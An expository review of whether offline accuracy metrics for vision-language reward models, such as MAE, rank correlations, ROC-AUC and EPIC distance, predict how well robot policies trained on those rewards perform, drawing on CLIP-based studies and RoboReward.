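# Do offline accuracy scores for vision-language rewards predict how well the trained policy performs?

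## How a vision-language reward is scored, and how a policy is judged

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot arm, chooses its next action. It takes in the current state, which for a robot mostly means camera images and joint positions, and puts out a movement. A reward is a number that grades the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected value of

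V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The task itself appears nowhere in this formula. It enters only through r, and if r pays for the wrong thing, a good learning algorithm will find the wrong thing efficiently.

In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute the reward r from the positions of the objects. In a real kitchen those positions aren't directly available, so engineers have either hand-built brittle rewards or had people label every attempt. A vision-language reward replaces both with a model that takes images or video of an agent and a text description of the task, and returns a score for training the agent. Many such models now exist. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

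The direct way to find out which reward model will train the best policy is to train a policy on each, but this takes robot time and people. Most papers therefore compare reward models with offline metrics, which measure accuracy on recorded behaviour and need no training run. The studies that measured both offline accuracy and policy success disagree about how well the first predicts the second. Lee and colleagues found a strong relation, while *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) found only a loose one.

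### From video and an instruction to a score

The oldest recipe measures similarity. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and its training pushes matching pairs to point in the same direction. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two lists as the reward:

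R(s) = (L · I) / (‖L‖ ‖I‖)

Here L encodes the instruction, for instance "a humanoid robot kneeling", and I encodes the image of state s. The reward is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a related method, RoboCLIP, which compares the text with a whole video and so gives one score per attempt.

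Another method asks a general vision-language model whether the robot completed the task, and gives a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. TOPReward, a 2026 method, instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true".

Progress grades are more detailed than a verdict. The RoboReward models grade a full attempt from 1 to 5. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a model gives each video frame a completion percentage from 0 to 100. Ma and colleagues shuffle every frame except the first because models that receive frames in their natural order tend to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot does. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reprints, also allows negative percentages for frames further from the goal than the starting scene.

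A model can also compare. Given a frame from before a movement and one from after it, the Robo-Dopamine model returns a signed number between −1 and 1, and chaining these steps gives progress over the attempt. Other models learn from judgments that one attempt is better than another, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

where uᵢ is the score of attempt i. Only differences matter here. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were, so such scores have an order but no natural zero, and measuring their distance from a human grade makes little sense. Some models combine several of these outputs. Robometer, from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, returns progress for each frame, a success prediction, and a preference when it receives two videos.

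### What the score does in training

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the reward model scores the result, the algorithm updates the policy, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for this, collects a batch of attempts, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how much one update can gain from shifting those probabilities, so that a lucky batch does not change the policy too much.

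Robot studies often use a more constrained method, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL). Many robot policies begin each action with random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. With the right sampling procedure, the same image and noise always produce the same movement. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) freeze this base policy and train a small second policy to pick the noise. In some real-robot cases, success rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts. Lee and colleagues, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, and the Robometer team all tested their rewards with DSRL. This matters for interpreting their results because DSRL can only pick movements that the frozen policy produces from some noise, while PPO changes the policy's weights and can move its behavior further from the original.

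Imitation learning uses the score differently. It trains a policy to copy recorded actions, and the reward model decides which recordings deserve copying. In filtered imitation, attempts below a threshold drop out of the training set. In weighted imitation every action stays, but some count for more. Ma and colleagues minimise

loss = −E[ exp(β(vₖ₊₁ − vₖ)) × log π(aₖ | oₖ) ]

where vₖ is the predicted progress at step k, π(aₖ | oₖ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action aₖ after observation oₖ, and β sets how sharply the weights differ. With β = 5, an action that raises progress by 0.1 gets a weight of about 1.65, and one that lowers it by 0.1 gets about 0.61.

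Selection involves no learning at all: the policy makes several attempts, or proposes several actions, and the highest score wins.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) separates these uses of a reward model by whether anything is optimized against the score. Good average accuracy is enough for sorting a fixed collection of recordings, because the recordings were made without access to the score. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, so a single exploitable region can make the score useless.

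An end-of-episode reward is one score for the whole attempt, while a dense reward arrives at many moments during it. A dense reward makes it easier for the algorithm to work out which of several hundred movements helped, but the model must also give every half-finished scene a sensible score. Dense rewards can also add up to more for an arm that hovers near the goal than for one that finishes. For example, if rewards are not discounted and the reward at each step is the current progress, an arm that finishes the task in ten even steps and stops collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5, while an arm that hovers at 0.8 for twenty steps collects 16. Rewarding the change in progress instead removes the incentive to hover, because the changes sum to final progress minus initial progress, however long the attempt takes.

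### Judging the policy

Policy success is the share of trials in which the trained policy completes the task. A simulator can check this from the state of the objects, but on a real robot a person has to watch. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues ran 20 trials for each policy on each task, in random order, with matched starting positions and without the judge knowing which policy was running. Some tasks also need a rule for what counts as completion. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to hold poses and counted an attempt as successful if the pose was right for at least half of the time steps.

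A policy has to be evaluated with a measure separate from the reward model used to train it, because a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in that model will still score highly on it.

Policy success does not measure the reward alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that it also depends on how the agent explores, the policy's architecture, how the scene resets between attempts and the dynamics of the environment. A bad result may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward.

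### The offline metrics, on five attempts

Suppose a robot tries five times to put a cup on a plate. A person watches the recordings and gives each attempt partial credit between 0 and 1, where 1 means the cup is on the plate. A reward model scores the same recordings.

| Attempt | Human label y | Prediction p | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | no |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
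| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | yes |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | yes |

**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average distance between prediction and label:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

The distances between the predictions and the labels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.24. A lower MAE is better. The labels must be numbers on the same scale as the predictions, which makes them fairly expensive to collect. On RoboReward's 1-to-5 scale, an MAE below 1 means the model is off by less than one grade on average.

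**Pearson correlation** measures how closely predictions and labels follow a straight line, whatever its slope, as long as the line rises:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where p̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and comes to 0.69 here. **Spearman correlation** is the same formula applied to ranks, with tied attempts sharing their average rank, and comes to 0.62. Pearson needs numerical labels; Spearman gets by with an ordering. The two scales need not match for either one.

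**Kendall's tau** looks at pairs of attempts. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, the version called tau-a is

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

The five attempts form ten pairs. The model orders seven correctly and two wrongly (2 against 3, and 2 against 4), and the human labels tie on attempts 4 and 5. So τ = (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5. Because the tied pair stays in the denominator, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.9. **Pairwise accuracy** leaves ties out, giving C/(C + D) = 7/9, or 0.78. It requires only human judgments of which attempt in a pair was better.

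Papers use Kendall's tau to measure trajectory ranking, the ordering of whole attempts from worst to best, but they compute it from different scores. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues average the predicted progress over the entire attempt, reasoning that reinforcement learning adds up dense rewards along the way. The Robometer paper uses the final score. A model that is right at the end of an attempt but wrong in the middle will do well when only the final score counts and badly when progress is averaged.

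**ROC-AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure:

ROC-AUC = (success–failure pairs in which the success scores higher) / (all success–failure pairs)

with half a point for a tied prediction. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. Attempt 4 scores below attempt 2 and the other five pairs are in order, so the value is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The only labels it needs are success and failure. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues get these from their partial credits by counting exactly 1.0 as success, so one round of human labelling on 250 rollouts serves both their metrics.

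**Precision and recall** use the same labels but require a decision about where to draw the line. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the model accepted:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP counts correctly accepted successes, FP false positives and FN false negatives. If scores of 0.4 and above count as success, the model accepts attempts 2, 4 and 5, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. If the threshold is raised to 0.6, the model accepts only attempt 5, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The reward model is the same in both cases, so a precision figure means little without its threshold.

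**Value-order correlation (VOC)** measures how well the predicted progress of frames in a single video of a successful attempt correlates with their order in time. Suppose five consecutive frames get 10, 30, 20, 60 and 90%. Ma and colleagues, who introduced the metric, define it as a rank correlation, which gives 0.90 here. The Robometer paper computes it as a Pearson correlation, which gives 0.92. VOC takes the least work of these metrics because the only label it needs is that the video shows a success. However, a score that only tracks elapsed time also gets a perfect 1.

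### One example in both directions

Take 100 recorded attempts from the same starting scene. They contain three behaviours, and two reward models score them.

| Behaviour | Attempts | True score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B | 49 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| C | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The first model is right 99 times out of 100, with an MAE of 0.01 and a Pearson correlation with the truth of about 0.95. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.96, and its ROC-AUC is 0.98 if B counts as success. These results would put it near the top of any benchmark. Yet a policy that maximises its reward does C every time, because the model gives C a score of 1.0 and B only 0.8. The average true score falls from 0.49 in the recordings to 0, while the model scores the policy at 1.0.

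This happens because an offline metric weights each behaviour by how often it occurs in the recordings, and C occurs once. Training then shifts the policy towards the behaviour with the inflated score, which makes that behaviour more common. Real cases tend to be less clear-cut. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training against learned rewards on a simulated drawer task increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

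How much harm C does depends on how the score is used. Filtered imitation with a threshold of 0.8 keeps 49 attempts at B and one at C, with an average true score of 0.78, so the flawed reward still produces much better training data than the unfiltered set. When the score is used to select the best of several new attempts, with the behaviours at the same frequencies, the chance of selecting C rises with the number of attempts, from about 4% with four to about 63% with 100.

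The second model is inaccurate nearly everywhere. It predicts 0.1 + 0.1 × the true score, so B, worth 0.8, gets 0.18. Its MAE is 0.34, which is 34 times that of the first model. But B still earns the highest reward, so a policy that maximises this reward does B. Pearson correlation and pairwise accuracy are both a perfect 1. Different reward functions can share the same best policy, so Rocamonde and colleagues compared rewards with a distance that ignores such differences.

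The rescaling can still cause problems in practice. A filter that accepts only scores above 0.5 would now reject all 100 attempts. The gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.06, so a little noise in the predictions could hide it from the learning algorithm. If the reward is dense and attempts vary in length, the constant 0.1 also rewards the robot for every extra step it takes. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a reward may be useful without being calibrated, while a well-calibrated one may be too sparse, noisy or resource-intensive for control.

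### Three claims inside the word "predict"

Each metric above compares one reward model's scores with labels across attempts. Testing whether a metric predicts policy success requires comparing reward models. Each reward model contributes one data point, which pairs its offline metric with the success of the policy trained on it. Data points are scarce because each one requires a training run. A relationship between the metric and policy success can support claims of different strength.

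In the weakest sense, an offline accuracy score predicts policy performance if it can be used to tell whether training on a reward will improve on the base policy. That is enough for discarding rewards that would not help.

A stronger claim is that the metric shows which of two rewards is better. Readers of a leaderboard usually take this one for granted, and it can fail while the weaker claim holds. Suppose that a base policy succeeds in 40% of trials and that four reward models have these results:

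| Reward model | MAE | Policy success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 10% |

Across all four models, the Pearson correlation between accuracy (lower MAE) and policy success is 0.98. Without the fourth model, it is −0.5, and the most accurate of the remaining three rewards trained the worst policy of the three. The high correlation came almost entirely from one model that nobody would have chosen. A metric might also rank several rewards perfectly even though every one of them makes the policy worse.

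The strongest claim is that the metric predicts the size of the gain, for example that the policy will succeed in ten more trials out of a hundred if the MAE falls by 0.2. A correlation coefficient cannot establish this, because it does not depend on scale. If all the differences in policy success in the table were a tenth as large, the coefficient would still be 0.98. To forecast a gain, a study has to estimate the slope on some tasks and test it on others. It also has to hold the base policy and the learning algorithm fixed, or show that the slope holds when they change.

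## Early CLIP rewards: distance to a reference reward and precision on labelled images

Two studies from late 2023 compared an offline metric for several vision-language rewards with the performance of policies trained on those rewards. Both computed their rewards from CLIP similarity. Few researchers would build a robot reward on plain CLIP similarity today, but the studies are still a good place to start because their rewards can be written in one line of algebra. Each study compared only four reward models, and such small comparisons are the main weakness of this kind of evidence.

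### A second prompt for the scene without the task

Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid on the cosine similarity between its image and a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A CLIP encoding also carries much that has nothing to do with the pose, like the background, and all of it can push the similarity up or down. The team therefore tried adding a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the task, here just "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's encoding b to the goal's encoding g stands roughly for what kneeling adds to the picture. Goal-baseline regularisation moves the image's encoding s towards the line through b and g, and then measures how far it is from the goal:

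R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α × proj(s) + (1 − α) × s − g‖²

Here proj(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and b, g and s all have length 1. With α = 0 the formula reduces to cosine similarity. With α = 1 only the position along the line counts, so anything relevant that the two prompts failed to capture has no effect.

How the simulator rendered the scene strongly affected success rates. In MountainCar, a toy task where a car must climb a hill, training failed with the standard plain graphics but reached 100% success for most values of α with a realistic mountain texture. On humanoid kneeling, realistic textures raised success from 36% to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

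With α = 0, the humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never managed "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible with any reward model.

### EPIC distance

Nobody had programmed a reward for kneeling, so a person had to watch the trained policies to evaluate them. To compare reward models with less work, the team used the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced this distance to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either.

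EPIC ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one such difference. Another is potential-based shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In the discounted sum over a long attempt, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so the best policy stays the same.

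EPIC's first step removes any such shaping. Let m(x) be the average reward for a move out of state x, and let m̄ be the average of m(x) over all states. The step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

A higher potential at s lowers both R and m(s), so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. Adding γm(s′) likewise cancels the effect of the potential at s′, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

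For example, suppose there are two states, standing and kneeling, and γ is 0.5. The plain reward is 1 for every move that ends in kneeling. The shaped reward adds a potential of 0 for standing and 2 for kneeling.

| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing to standing | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Standing to kneeling | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kneeling to standing | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
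| Kneeling to kneeling | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a collection of moves, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The first step reduces the distance between the two rewards in the table from 0.38 to 0, which is right because both make kneeling the best policy.

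For a pose, the reward depends only on the state that the humanoid reaches, so EPIC's first step just subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect correlations. The EPIC distance is then the correlation between the CLIP score and a label of 1 for kneeling or 0 for not kneeling, rewritten as a distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises the first step for evaluating learned rewards on moves outside their training data, but this doesn't matter here because subtracting a constant leaves the distance unchanged.

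### Where the labelled images came from

The correlation still depends on which images are included. Rocamonde and colleagues took the training run in which the largest CLIP model gave the highest reward, ran every saved policy from it, and pooled the frames. One author labelled each frame as kneeling or not.

Gleave and colleagues had already shown that the distance between two rewards can depend heavily on the data used to measure it. They used a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage was only 0.00005 away from the true reward when measured on an expert's moves, closer than any of the learned rewards they tested, but 0.397 away when measured on a mixture of expert and random moves. Policies trained on Mirage earned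 an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

With the mixed data, EPIC distance did separate the good learned rewards from the bad. The two rewards at distances of 0.03 and 0.06 trained policies with returns of about −5.5, while the two at 0.40 and 0.89 led to returns of −27.3 and −30.7. These four rewards didn't come from vision-language models, but they are decent evidence that EPIC can tell good rewards from bad ones when the data cover the states a policy might visit.

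The kneeling frames are better than pure expert data because some come from early, clumsy versions of the policy. But every version was trained on the reward from the largest CLIP model. If a smaller model gives too high a reward to some odd pose, that pose may never appear among the frames. This is a real possibility, because a blog post about the work, *VLM-RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, reports that preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking. In reward hacking, the policy raises its reward without doing the task. The behaviour disappeared with bigger models.

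Gleave and colleagues did prove a guarantee. If a policy is optimal for the wrong reward, its loss of true return is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, grows when the data cover the policy's behaviour poorly. For the humanoid γ was 0.95. Suppose that half of the frames show kneeling and the distance is 0.4. Then the bound permits a loss of about 90 even with K = 1, although a policy that kneels forever earns only 20. So the bound rules nothing out at distances like these. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and showed that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case loss as they define it. Whether the distance is any use for CLIP rewards is therefore an empirical matter.

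### A gradual distance and a sudden success

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task, with two training runs for each. They plot the distances on an axis marked from 0.4 to 0.6. A distance of 0.4 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 with the human labels, and a distance of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

| CLIP model, smallest first | EPIC distance to human labels | Human-judged success |
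|---|---|---|
| RN50 | largest | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | second largest | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | second smallest | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | smallest | 100% |

The distance shrinks almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but the success rate stays at zero for three models and then jumps to 100%.

The jump between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 looks real, at least for these runs. A strict pass mark could have created it, since an attempt in which the humanoid kneels 40% of the time counts as a failure, but the team's raw labels, which sort attempts by how long the humanoid knelt, show the same stark gap. The task isn't all-or-nothing either, since the experiments with textures produced success rates of 36% and 91%.

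Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that EPIC distance correlates well with policy performance, and their blog post calls it "pretty predictive empirically". Both descriptions are generous given the results. The distance ranked the one working model first, but an unrelated metric would have had a one-in-four chance of doing the same. The distance also didn't indicate that ViT-H-14, which ranked second, would fail completely. A correlation coefficient would hide this failure, since four evenly spaced distances would still have a correlation with success of magnitude 0.77. The team acknowledges that the point at which training starts to work is difficult to predict.

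Regularisation also tests the metric, because it changes the EPIC distance without changing the size of the model. It improved the distance on kneeling for every CLIP model, and most for the small ones. But the largest model already reached 100% on kneeling without it, which left no room for improvement. When the team tried regularisation on the three poses that the humanoid had failed to master, a little made no visible difference and more made the results worse. This doesn't support the metric, but it isn't clear evidence against it either, because they did not measure EPIC distance again for those poses.

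### Negative descriptions and a threshold

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a Google DeepMind team asked outright whether offline metrics can predict how well an agent will do. Their reward compares the goal with other descriptions. Given an image and a goal such as "lift the pink boat", they computed the image's similarity to the goal and to a set of negatives, which are descriptions of other tasks in the same environment. A softmax then turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

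p = exp(similarity to goal / τ) / Σ exp(similarity to each description / τ)

The sum includes the goal, and the temperature τ controls how much a small lead in similarity raises p. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. For example, with τ = 0.02, similarities of 0.30 for the goal and 0.28 and 0.25 for two negatives give p = 0.69. The reward is then 1 if β is 0.5, but 0 if β is 0.8. An image that resembles every description equally well gets no reward, however high the similarities are. The attempt ends at the first reward, so a false positive also prevents the agent from finishing the task.

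The team trained agents from scratch in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and places objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it opens apps. The CLIP models stayed frozen, and the agents never received the true reward. During training, the CLIP reward and the true reward rose together, with a steady gap between them. The team saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

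For the offline test, they ran four CLIP models with 0.2 to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings and varied β to trace precision against recall. Larger models had better curves, and agents trained with them earned higher true returns on held-out tasks. The team concluded that better offline accuracy translates into better agents.

The absolute numbers are surprisingly poor. The plot of the curves covers precision only up to 0.30 and recall only up to 0.25, so over the range shown at least seven in ten rewards were false positives. Yet the plot of true returns extends to 0.8. A likely part of the explanation is that precision depends on how common success is. Suppose that a reward model detects 20% of successes and wrongly rewards 1% of failures. If 2% of the recorded states are successes, its precision is 0.29. If half of them are, its precision is 0.95, with no change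 to the model. An agent that improves makes successes more common, so a precision figure from old recordings can badly understate how often the reward is right later in training. (It can also overstate it, if the agent discovers a state that the model wrongly rewards.)

On the phone tasks, agents trained with the goal worded as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" did better than those trained with "Open [TASK]", perhaps because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures rather than give orders. Since textures also affected the humanoid results, an accuracy score for a CLIP reward applies only to the prompt and style of graphics used to measure it.

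### What four models can show

Both studies varied accuracy mainly by changing model size, so it is hard to tell whether the offline metric predicts anything that size doesn't. In the kneeling experiment, ranking the models by parameter count would have given the same order as EPIC distance, without any labels. Showing that the metric adds something would require comparing reward models of similar size but different accuracy. The DeepMind team had one such pair, two 0.8-billion-parameter models with different image encoders, but they discuss only the trend with size in the text.

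The range of tasks was just as narrow. Rocamonde and colleagues compared model sizes only on kneeling because human evaluation was expensive, and the DeepMind team ran their comparison only in Playhouse. Neither study reports a correlation coefficient between the offline metric and policy success, and with four models it would have meant little. The results are consistent with the idea that a much better CLIP reward trains a better policy, but they can't show whether a slightly better one does.

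In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images and video, to judge whether an agent had completed its task. They measured accuracy offline in nearly all of their experiments. In a simulated playroom, the detector was 83% accurate on new attempts at familiar tasks but 59% accurate on unfamiliar tasks, where guessing gives 50%. On a real robot that inserts and removes gears, a purpose-built detector was more accurate than Flamingo with the usual camera view. When the camera moved, the purpose-built detector's accuracy on one task fell to about 51%, while Flamingo's stayed at about 90%.

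Du and colleagues compared trained policies only once, using filtered imitation on the task of inserting a large gear. The purpose-built detector was 99.1% accurate and Flamingo 95.0%, so Flamingo made more than five times as many errors. The policies trained on attempts each detector accepted succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials, respectively. Du and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that the gap in accuracy made little difference to the policy. But with 100 trials each, the uncertainty on the difference in success rates is about 13 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Filtering recordings is also a less demanding test of a reward than reinforcement learning.

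### What replaced CLIP similarity

The problems with CLIP similarity persisted. *MARVL* (2026) compares images from five simulated robot tasks with the five matching instructions and finds that the correct pairs can barely be distinguished from the wrong ones. *Yuheng* (2026) notes that distances between encodings often lack a calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and degrade when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes. Cosine similarity also rewarded plainly wrong behaviour in later experiments.

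Some newer methods learn a reward from comparisons between attempts, usually with a separate model for each task. Others, including RoboReward, Robometer and FLORA, fine-tune a large vision-language model on many robot recordings and have it grade attempts or estimate progress. FLORA has 27 billion parameters and predicts outcomes, the quality of individual steps and rubric scores. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) found that simple ranking objectives were more accurate and robust, and suggests that much of the apparent progress could come from differences in data and architecture rather than from newer training methods.

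CLIP similarity is still used where speed matters. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses it to give a reward at every step. In a small preliminary test, it judged 13 of 18 transitions correctly and ran 400 times faster than the best method based on written captions, which judged 12 correctly. CLIP similarity is also a baseline for newer methods. *MVR* (2026) includes the method of Rocamonde and colleagues in its comparison, but runs it with ViT-H-14, the model size with which the policy never learned to kneel.

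## RoboReward: a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy success

The strongest published evidence that an offline metric predicts policy success comes from RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues (January 2026). In simulation, the accuracy of their reward models had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on them, a relation the CLIP studies had only suggested. They then built a public benchmark around the same accuracy measure, MAE, and trained a real robot arm with two of the models they had ranked.

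### One model at several stages of training

The simulated tasks come from Robomimic, a standard set of manipulation problems. In Lift the arm picks up a cube, in Can it moves a can into a bin, and in Square it fits a square nut over a peg. The base policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, and DSRL improved it by choosing its starting noise.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, to grade a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. They made the labels by dividing the simulator's progress score, which runs from 0 to 1, into five bins. To get reward models of different quality, they saved copies of the model (checkpoints) at several stages of fine-tuning and included the original model. For each one, they computed the MAE on Robomimic episodes held back from training, ran DSRL until the policy stopped improving, and measured the policy's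 true success in the simulator.

RoboReward plots policy success against the largest possible MAE minus the model's MAE, so that better models appear further right. The subtraction only flips the sign of the correlation, which would be −0.83 against plain MAE.

A correlation of 0.83 means that a straight line fitted to accuracy accounts for 69% of the variance in policy success (0.83² = 0.69). Its typical prediction error is still about 56% of the standard deviation of the success rates, because √(1 − 0.69) is about 0.56. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points, the predictions would typically be off by about 17 points.

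### How far the 0.83 carries

Lee and colleagues don't state in the text how many data points the correlation rests on, and they give no confidence interval. The 95% interval around 0.83 would run from 0.06 to 0.98 with six independent points, and from 0.55 to 0.94 with 15. Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

RoboReward also doesn't report whether the correlation holds within each task or only when the three tasks are pooled. Suppose every checkpoint has an MAE of about 0.3 on an easy task, where every policy succeeds in about 95% of trials, and an MAE of about 0.6 on a hard task, where every policy succeeds in about 50%. Pooling these two tasks would give a correlation close to −1 between MAE and success, even if the more accurate checkpoints trained no better policies on either task.

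The reward models varied widely in quality, from one that had never learned the grading scale to one that had finished fine-tuning, and this wide range raises the correlation. If their errors varied only a quarter as much, with the same slope and scatter, the correlation would drop from 0.83 to about 0.35. Someone choosing among the top few models on a leaderboard faces roughly this narrower range.

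All the reward models also came from one family and were trained on the same kind of labels. Most kinds of error tend to shrink together during fine-tuning, so ROC-AUC or Kendall's tau might have tracked policy success just as well as MAE did. Models from different families can reach the same MAE while making quite different errors. One may score successes too low and another may score failures too high, and this experiment doesn't show which would train the better policy.

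Finally, the labels, the held-out episodes and the success rates all came from the same simulator. A lab that wants to train a robot in a new kitchen usually has no labelled episodes from that kitchen, only a benchmark score from other robots in other rooms. The simulation experiment does not measure how well accuracy on such a benchmark carries over to the new kitchen.

The experiment supports using labels from the target domain to choose between checkpoints of one model. Lee and colleagues chose their final reward models in a similar way, picking the checkpoint with the lowest MAE on validation episodes.

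### Why the binary reward did worse

Lee and colleagues also used the same simulated tasks to compare reward formats. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to predict success or failure, progress as a number from 0 to 1, or progress as a grade from 1 to 5. They averaged the training curves over three random seeds. Policies trained with either progress reward did almost as well as those trained with the simulator's own reward, while policies trained with the learned binary reward did significantly worse.

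The simulator's own reward was also binary, so DSRL can learn well from a binary reward that is always right. The trouble starts when a model has to predict that reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a useful success reward. But mistakes may also do more harm in the binary format. A progress model that isn't sure whether the nut is fully on the peg can give a 4 instead of a 5, and the policy still gets most of the reward, whereas a binary model has to give all of it or none. The paper reports no accuracy for the binary model, so it's impossible to tell whether that model made more mistakes or whether its mistakes did more harm.

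MAE can't be compared between binary and graded rewards. A binary model that is wrong in one episode out of ten has an MAE of 0.1, while a graded model that is off by one grade in half of the episodes has an MAE of 0.5. Dividing each by the width of its scale (1 and 4) gives 0.1 and 0.125. The binary model still looks slightly better, even though each of its errors mistakes a success for a failure or the reverse, and the graded model is never off by more than one grade.

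Converting the grades to a binary reward doesn't solve the problem. If only a 5 counts as success, a model that gives half of all successes a 4 misses that half. Anyone who trains on RoboReward's grades has to decide how to turn them into a reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rescales them to between 0 and 1 and tests this against raw and binarised versions.

Lee and colleagues settled on the five grades for their benchmark because people can assign them more consistently than a continuous score.

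### RoboRewardBench

Large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so a reward model could do well on them by giving every video a 5. Open X-Embodiment, the main source for the benchmark, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of successes by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made partial progress on putting the pepper on a shelf, and none on cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini analysed the videos, planned the alternative instructions and checked the resulting labels.

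Natural failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies in real scenes and score each attempt from 0 to 100. RoboReward converted these scores to its five grades. A 1 means the final state shows no relevant change, a 4 means it misses one minor requirement, and a 5 means it meets every requirement.

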